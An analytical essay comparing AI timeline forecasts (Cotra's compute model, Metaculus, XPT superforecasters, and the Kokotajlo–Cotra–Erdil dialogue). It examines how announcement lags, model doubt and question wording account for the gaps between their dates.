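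AI was already affecting output in another way, through spending on data centres. This spending had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US output, according to the Harvard economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the spending had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment was imported. Including the effect of higher share prices, which make households richer and more willing to spend, brought the estimate to 0.6%.

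These gains would have appeared even if the data centres had produced nothing useful, so they are not a sign that AI has begun to transform the economy. They could also disappear if investors lost confidence. Furman left any productivity gains out of the simulation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Some experts see a larger effect. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports one Stanford expert's view that the US is moving into the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On a J-curve, productivity first falls while firms pay people to work out how to use a technology, then rises once they succeed. Furman also sees a J-curve. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a report for the Chinese news service Yicai, writes that Furman divides firms into those still experimenting at a loss, a majority that have not really started, and perhaps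 10% that have already made large gains. The report also quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who finds no AI effect in the figures. By his calculation, US firms in 2026 were getting slightly less out of the same workers and equipment than before.

The AI of 2026 still can't do most jobs from start to finish, so its small national effect doesn't show that adoption will take decades. Work that AI could already take over is a better test. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his 35-person council did. But when he said publicly that he would choose AI over 20 staff members who had PhDs or were working toward one, the reaction was mostly hostile, including from friends and former colleagues. He treats whether AI *should* replace such people as a separate and more important question,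 partly because people learn by doing that work. An employer who agrees may keep its staff for years after AI could replace them, even if no regulation or technical obstacle prevents the change.

Furman forecasts that US labour productivity will grow by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley expect. At 2.5%, output per hour doubles in 28 years instead of 47. Cotra's growth standard requires the whole economy to double in two and a half years.

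## How much of the disagreement comes from dating different events?

To compare an affordability date with a crowd's date for an announcement, a reader has to add a lag to the affordability date, which makes the compute model's date later. This widens the gap between the two forecasts if the crowd's date is earlier than the model's, and narrows it only if the crowd's date is later.

### Metaculus and the superforecasters in October 2022

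Forecasts changed quickly in 2022, so the medians being compared should come from the same day. Forecasters in the XPT, the tournament held that year, stopped updating on 31 October, and Hadshar gives the Metaculus medians for that day. Cotra's model forecasts affordable compute in 2052. Adding three years to build the data centre, train the system and announce it gives 2055.

| Forecast on 31 October 2022 | Median | Compared with 2052 | Compared with 2055 |
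|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2028 | 24 years earlier | 27 years earlier |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2040 | 12 years earlier | 15 years earlier |
| XPT experts, advanced AI | 2046 | 6 years earlier | 9 years earlier |
| XPT superforecasters, advanced AI | 2060 | 8 years later | 5 years later |

The lag between compute becoming affordable and general AI being announced can't explain why Metaculus forecasters expected AI sooner than Cotra's model suggested. If somebody announces general AI in 2040, the compute for it probably became affordable a few years earlier, so allowing for the lag makes the disagreement larger. For the superforecasters, the lag accounts for three of the eight years of disagreement.

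Three years is a generous allowance, because Cotra's spending forecasts are already for the year a training run ends. Allowing only for further training and the wait for an announcement would add about a year at most.

The 20-year gap between the superforecasters' forecast and Metaculus's general AI forecast doesn't come from dating different events either. Both questions resolve only when a system becomes publicly known, and Hadshar notes that the XPT's test includes only some of the conditions in the harder Metaculus question. A system should pass the easier test sooner, yet the superforecasters gave the later date, so the gap would probably have been wider if both groups had answered the same question.

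Cotra's often-quoted date of 2050 was her median for the arrival of TAI itself, after she had weighed delays against cheaper ways to build it, so adding three years would count the lag twice. The only lag left to add is the wait for an announcement, which the GPT-4 case suggests is eight months or less. The same applies to her revised median of 2040, from August 2022, which happened to equal the Metaculus median for general AI that October. She had closed the gap between the two forecasts by changing her inputs and lowering her bar for TAI, and lags played almost no part.

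### The size of a three-year lag

Cotra's model gives an 8% chance that the compute is affordable by 2030 and a 46% chance by 2050, so the probability rises by about two percentage points a year. If the announcement comes three years after the compute is affordable, the chance of an announcement by 2050 is the chance that the compute is affordable by 2047, or about 40%. The lag therefore lowers the 2050 probability by about six points.

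Forecasters disagreed by much more than six points. In January 2023 Samotsvety gave a 63% chance that somebody would develop AI able to pass its demanding Turing test by 2050, and the XPT superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by then. A three-year lag increases the model's distance from Samotsvety from 17 points to 23, and reduces its distance from the superforecasters from about 26 points to about 20. (Samotsvety's question doesn't wait for an announcement, so the right lag for it is slightly shorter.)

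The same three-year lag has a larger effect on the early part of the curve than on the late part. It halves the 2030 probability, from roughly 8% to the 4% that the model gives for 2027. After 2050 the probability rises by only about 0.6 points a year, so the lag lowers it by about two points.

Forecasters who argue about the compute requirement can convert a lag into the same units:

orders of magnitude = lag in years × log₁₀(g)

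where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Two years equal 1.1 orders of magnitude if g is 3.6, the growth rate that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra and Davidson. They equal 2.1 orders of magnitude at the measured rate of 10.7. *Takeoff speeds update*, which revises Davidson's model with newer data, puts growth at about 12-fold a year, and two years then equal 2.2 orders of magnitude.

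So a forecaster who forgets a two-year lag makes the same error as one who sets the compute requirement 13 times too low at the slower rate, or about 114 times too low at the faster one. The central values of Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors are 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, and the error equals about a third of that distance at the slower rate and about three-fifths at the faster one.

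### Why an average lag gives only a rough answer

Subtracting three years from every date treats the lag as fixed, but it could be short in some futures and very long in others. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, Barnett's 2023 forecast, made this point about regulation.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the lag is one year and a 20% chance that it is 11 years, for an average of three years. The chance of an announcement by 2050 is then 80% of the model's figure for 2049 plus 20% of its figure for 2039, or about 40%. The simpler calculation, which uses only the average lag, gives the same result because the curve is almost straight between those years. The two methods give different answers where the curve bends, as it does before 2030 and after 2050.

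The error is larger if the lag depends on when the compute becomes affordable. Cotra, for example, expected delays to matter most in the near term. Suppose the lag is five years if the compute becomes affordable before 2040 and one year otherwise. The average lag is a little over two years, but the median moves by only one year, from 2052 to 2053, because every system with a five-year lag has already arrived by 2045. The chance of an announcement by 2035 falls from about 16% to 8%. Shifting the whole forecast by the average lag would therefore overstate the change in the median and understate the change at the early end.

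The lag can also be negative if researchers find a cheaper method. A forecaster with the full distributions can account for all of this by drawing an affordability date and a lag together many times and counting how many of the sums fall before each year. Published forecasts rarely give enough detail for that, so a comparison of medians could easily be wrong by a year or two.

### The superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

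Forecasters in the XPT also predicted the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put the superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged. Cotra's original version and this one date the same event, so any difference between their dates comes from the inputs.

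| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' medians, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in the mid-2020s | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run in the mid-2020s | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Compute affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
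| Compute affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Compute affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

Spending makes the most difference. At the superforecasters' growth rate, the largest training run in 2050 costs about $300 million. On Cotra's path, it reaches the model's ceiling of 1% of US output, or roughly $500 billion, more than 1,000 times as much. The superforecasters also expect compute prices to fall more slowly, which reduces the compute they project by a further factor of eight or nine.

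They expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but this made up for only part of the loss. Their estimate of the rate came from a question about image recognition. Hadshar tried a lower rate, as Cotra had done with her own estimate, and the results barely changed.

With their inputs, Cotra's model reaches a 20% chance of affordable compute in 2050 instead of around 2037, a difference of 13 years. The median moves from 2052 to about 2080, a shift of 28 years. Even when Hadshar used the most aggressive plausible value for every input, the chance by 2050 was 32%, well below Cotra's. The most conservative values gave 7%.

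Some of this disagreement came from a poor forecast. By 2023 Epoch AI had estimated the actual price of compute and the cost of the largest training run up to then. Hadshar found it striking that the tournament's forecasts were already inaccurate, since the forecasters had made them after Cotra's and for an earlier date. The largest training runs now cost far more than $35 million. Anyone using the superforecasters' 20% today would first have to correct the spending figure, which would bring it much closer to Cotra's.

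### What the superforecasters said when asked directly

A forecaster can predict chip prices without believing that enough chips will produce transformative AI. Hadshar warns against reading the model's output as the superforecasters' overall view, and their direct answers were much lower than that output.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for TAI affordable by 2070, from Cotra's model with their inputs | 35% | Not given |
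| TAI by 2070, from Epoch AI's Direct Approach with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| AGI by 2070, stated in the survey after the tournament | 13% | 25% |
| TAI by 2070, stated in the same survey | 3.8% | 16% |
| World output more than 15% above its previous peak in some year by 2100, stated in the tournament | 2.75% | 19% |

The survey defined TAI by the same 15% rise in output. The gap between 35% and 3.8% therefore reflects everything that must happen between an affordable training run and an economic boom, including adoption, which could be slow enough to prevent a boom altogether.

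Lags would have to last decades to explain the whole gap. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model passes 3.8% in about 2031, so their 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070 implies a lag of 39 years. Their 13% for AGI implies about 28 years. Their 2.75% for 2100 implies nearly 70 years, because the model passes that figure in about 2030. A single fixed lag therefore can't explain both the 2070 and 2100 answers. Raising the 2100 figure to 3.8%, so that it is no lower than the one for 2070, still leaves a lag of 69 years.

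Doubt about the model can produce the same gap with no lag. A superforecaster who thought Cotra's approach had an 11% chance of being right, and who expected no TAI otherwise, would reduce 35% to 3.8%. The direct answers are therefore compatible with any lag from zero to 39 years. The 39-year upper limit assumes that doubts about the model never raised the answers.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses the superforecasters' trends again, but takes the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of the brain. The probability of TAI by 2070 is 53%, compared with 35% from Cotra's model. The respondents and their expectations about lags are the same, so the 18-point difference comes from the choice of model. With Epoch AI's own default inputs, which extend past trends, the Direct Approach gives a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050.

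Some of the superforecasters' answers were also too high for a simple lag between affordable compute and AGI to explain. They put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100 at about 75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives only a 60% chance that the compute is affordable by then. Their median for advanced AI was 2060, but the same model gives only about a 27% chance of affordable compute by that year. If Cotra's compute requirement were right and Bostrom waited for a system that met it, the chance that he would affirm AGI by a given year could not exceed the chance that the compute was affordable by then.

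Easier tests probably account for part of this. Hadshar infers from the forecasts that the superforecasters considered advanced AI easier to achieve than TAI, and an easier target needs less compute. The superforecasters also gave later dates when a question named AGI or TAI than when it described a test or a person's opinion. A question's wording can apparently change a forecast by more than any plausible lag.

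### Three medians for one event

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, 2023) records three hours of written discussion in which Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil all forecast the same event, with Habryka as moderator. Each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The question was about what AI could do, so they didn't have to allow for the years employers might take to use it.

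| Forecaster | Median wait from 2023 | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a compute model. Kokotajlo said the main difference was that his compute requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he expected nearly all of the training to consist of short tasks. He suggested 100 trillion data points from predicting the next moment, plus at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each.

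If each prediction covers about a second, both parts of Kokotajlo's mixture contain 10^14 seconds of experience, and the average data point lasts two seconds. In Cotra's medium-horizon case, as he described it, the average data point lasts between 10,000 and a million seconds. Training on his mixture therefore takes 5,000 to 500,000 times less compute. Making up that difference would take seven to ten years at 3.6-fold yearly growth, or about four to five and a half years at 10.7-fold growth.

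By the time of the dialogue, Cotra had largely accepted this point about short tasks, so it can't account for all nine years between them. She still thought AI was poor at learning new skills from a few examples and at handling strange or hostile inputs. She thought both weaknesses could be overcome, but only with larger models and more work. She also doubted that TAI would arrive while developers could still expand by buying more of the available chips, and she expected progress to slow once they had to wait for the chip industry to grow.

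Cotra and Kokotajlo discussed practical delays. Cotra said that the AI products of 2023 were about as good as she had naively expected for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted that he too had underestimated how much tedious work it takes to make a system useful, and how slowly companies would act. But he didn't think this was their main disagreement, because it "basically pushes things back by a few years" and doesn't change the compute requirement. He also thought a developer could use a model for its own research without the polishing that a public product needs.

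The three also treated deliberate delays differently. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would slow AI by no more than a year. Cotra included regulation and public relations in a long tail of reasons why things might go slowly, and Erdil worried more about obstacles nobody had listed. Forecasters who agree on which event to date can still disagree about which delays to include, though in this case Kokotajlo's assumption could account for only a small part of the gap.

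Erdil's date was much later because he doubted the whole approach. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think Davidson's model had captured most of what mattered. In that case, he said, his forecast would roughly match Cotra's. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

Doubt about a compute model can produce a gap of decades by itself. Cotra gave a 50% chance by 2036. Someone who gives her model half the weight, and sees no chance by that date if it is wrong, gets 25%. Suppose that by 2063 the chance is 90% if her model is right and 10% if it is wrong. The total is then 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%, which matches Erdil's median. Apart from the two medians, these numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on a compute model's output, date the same event and still differ by 27 years.

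Kokotajlo objected to lengthening a forecast just because projects tend to run late. Trends such as Moore's Law already include past delays, so he saw no reason to assume they would suddenly slow. This argument is stronger for chip prices, which have decades of data, than for the last steps to a system nobody has built.

In later comments on *AI Timelines*, one reader found that AI had progressed substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, but more slowly than Kokotajlo had seemed to expect for 2024. The reader had moved to the geometric mean of Kokotajlo's and Cotra's forecasts, which is about seven years from the dialogue, or early 2031.

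### 2027 and 2040

By November 2026, the stated dates at the two ends of this debate were only 13 years apart. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040.

These are different events. A company could replace its researchers with AI while people still drove lorries and repaired roofs, but full automation also needs capable robots. Patel doesn't say whether full automation means that machines could do all the work or that they actually do it. Adoption could make the second happen years after the first.

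On the podcast, the two men also forecast the same event, the arrival before 2029 of AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Their real disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding ways to get more from a fixed supply of chips and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil describes this as perhaps ten years of progress in six months and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years.

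Patel reports that the two agreed this was not a huge difference in probability, even though their median dates look far apart. A simplified forecast shows how both can be true. Suppose a software-only singularity would bring expert-beating AI before 2029, and that otherwise it is equally likely to arrive in any of the 30 years from 2029 to 2058. Someone who gives the singularity a 55% chance has a median before 2029. At 45% the median is 2031, and at 20% it is 2040. In this example, the whole gap between 2027 and 2040 could come from disagreement about one probability, even if both forecasters are dating the same event.

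That distribution is invented, and some of Erdil's 13 extra years surely come from the harder event. In 2023, Barnett added about four years for robots. If Erdil thinks full automation will come four years after AI surpasses every human expert, his median for the expert-beating AI is 2036, nine years after 2027. If he also requires that the AI actually be in use, and allows ten years between the two events, that median is 2030. But he gave only a 20% chance before 2029, so a median of 2030 would require him to put another 30 percentage points on the following two years or so. That is hard to reconcile with his doubts about a sudden acceleration. The harder event therefore probably explains a few of the 13 years, and the dispute over self-improving software explains most of them.

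Erdil's median for the event he first forecast has probably moved earlier by more than the 23 years between his first and last dates, because the later dates are for more demanding events. His median was about 2063 in the 2023 dialogue, about 2045 in his 2025 forecast from Nvidia's revenue, and 2040 in the podcast. The event changed from AI that could do 99% of remote jobs to the automation of all remote work, and then of work in general.

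A lag of a year or two matters more in these forecasts than it did in Cotra's. Her median forecast in 2020 put affordable compute 32 years away, so a two-year lag would have lengthened the wait by 6%. If a superhuman AI researcher is ten months away, the same lag would more than triple the wait.

Short forecasts also concentrate their probability in a short period. Most of the methods in Lifland and colleagues' update put the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, a range of less than a year and a half. These methods date an event inside a company, and a two-year delay before the public learned of it would be longer than the whole range.

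The effect on a yes-or-no question can be just as large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the AI researcher arrives in 2027, spread evenly over the year at five percentage points a month. If its developer takes eight months to announce it, the chance of an announcement by the end of 2027 is only 20%, because the system would have to arrive by the end of April. On Cotra's curve between 2030 and 2050, the same delay lowers the probability by a little over one percentage point.
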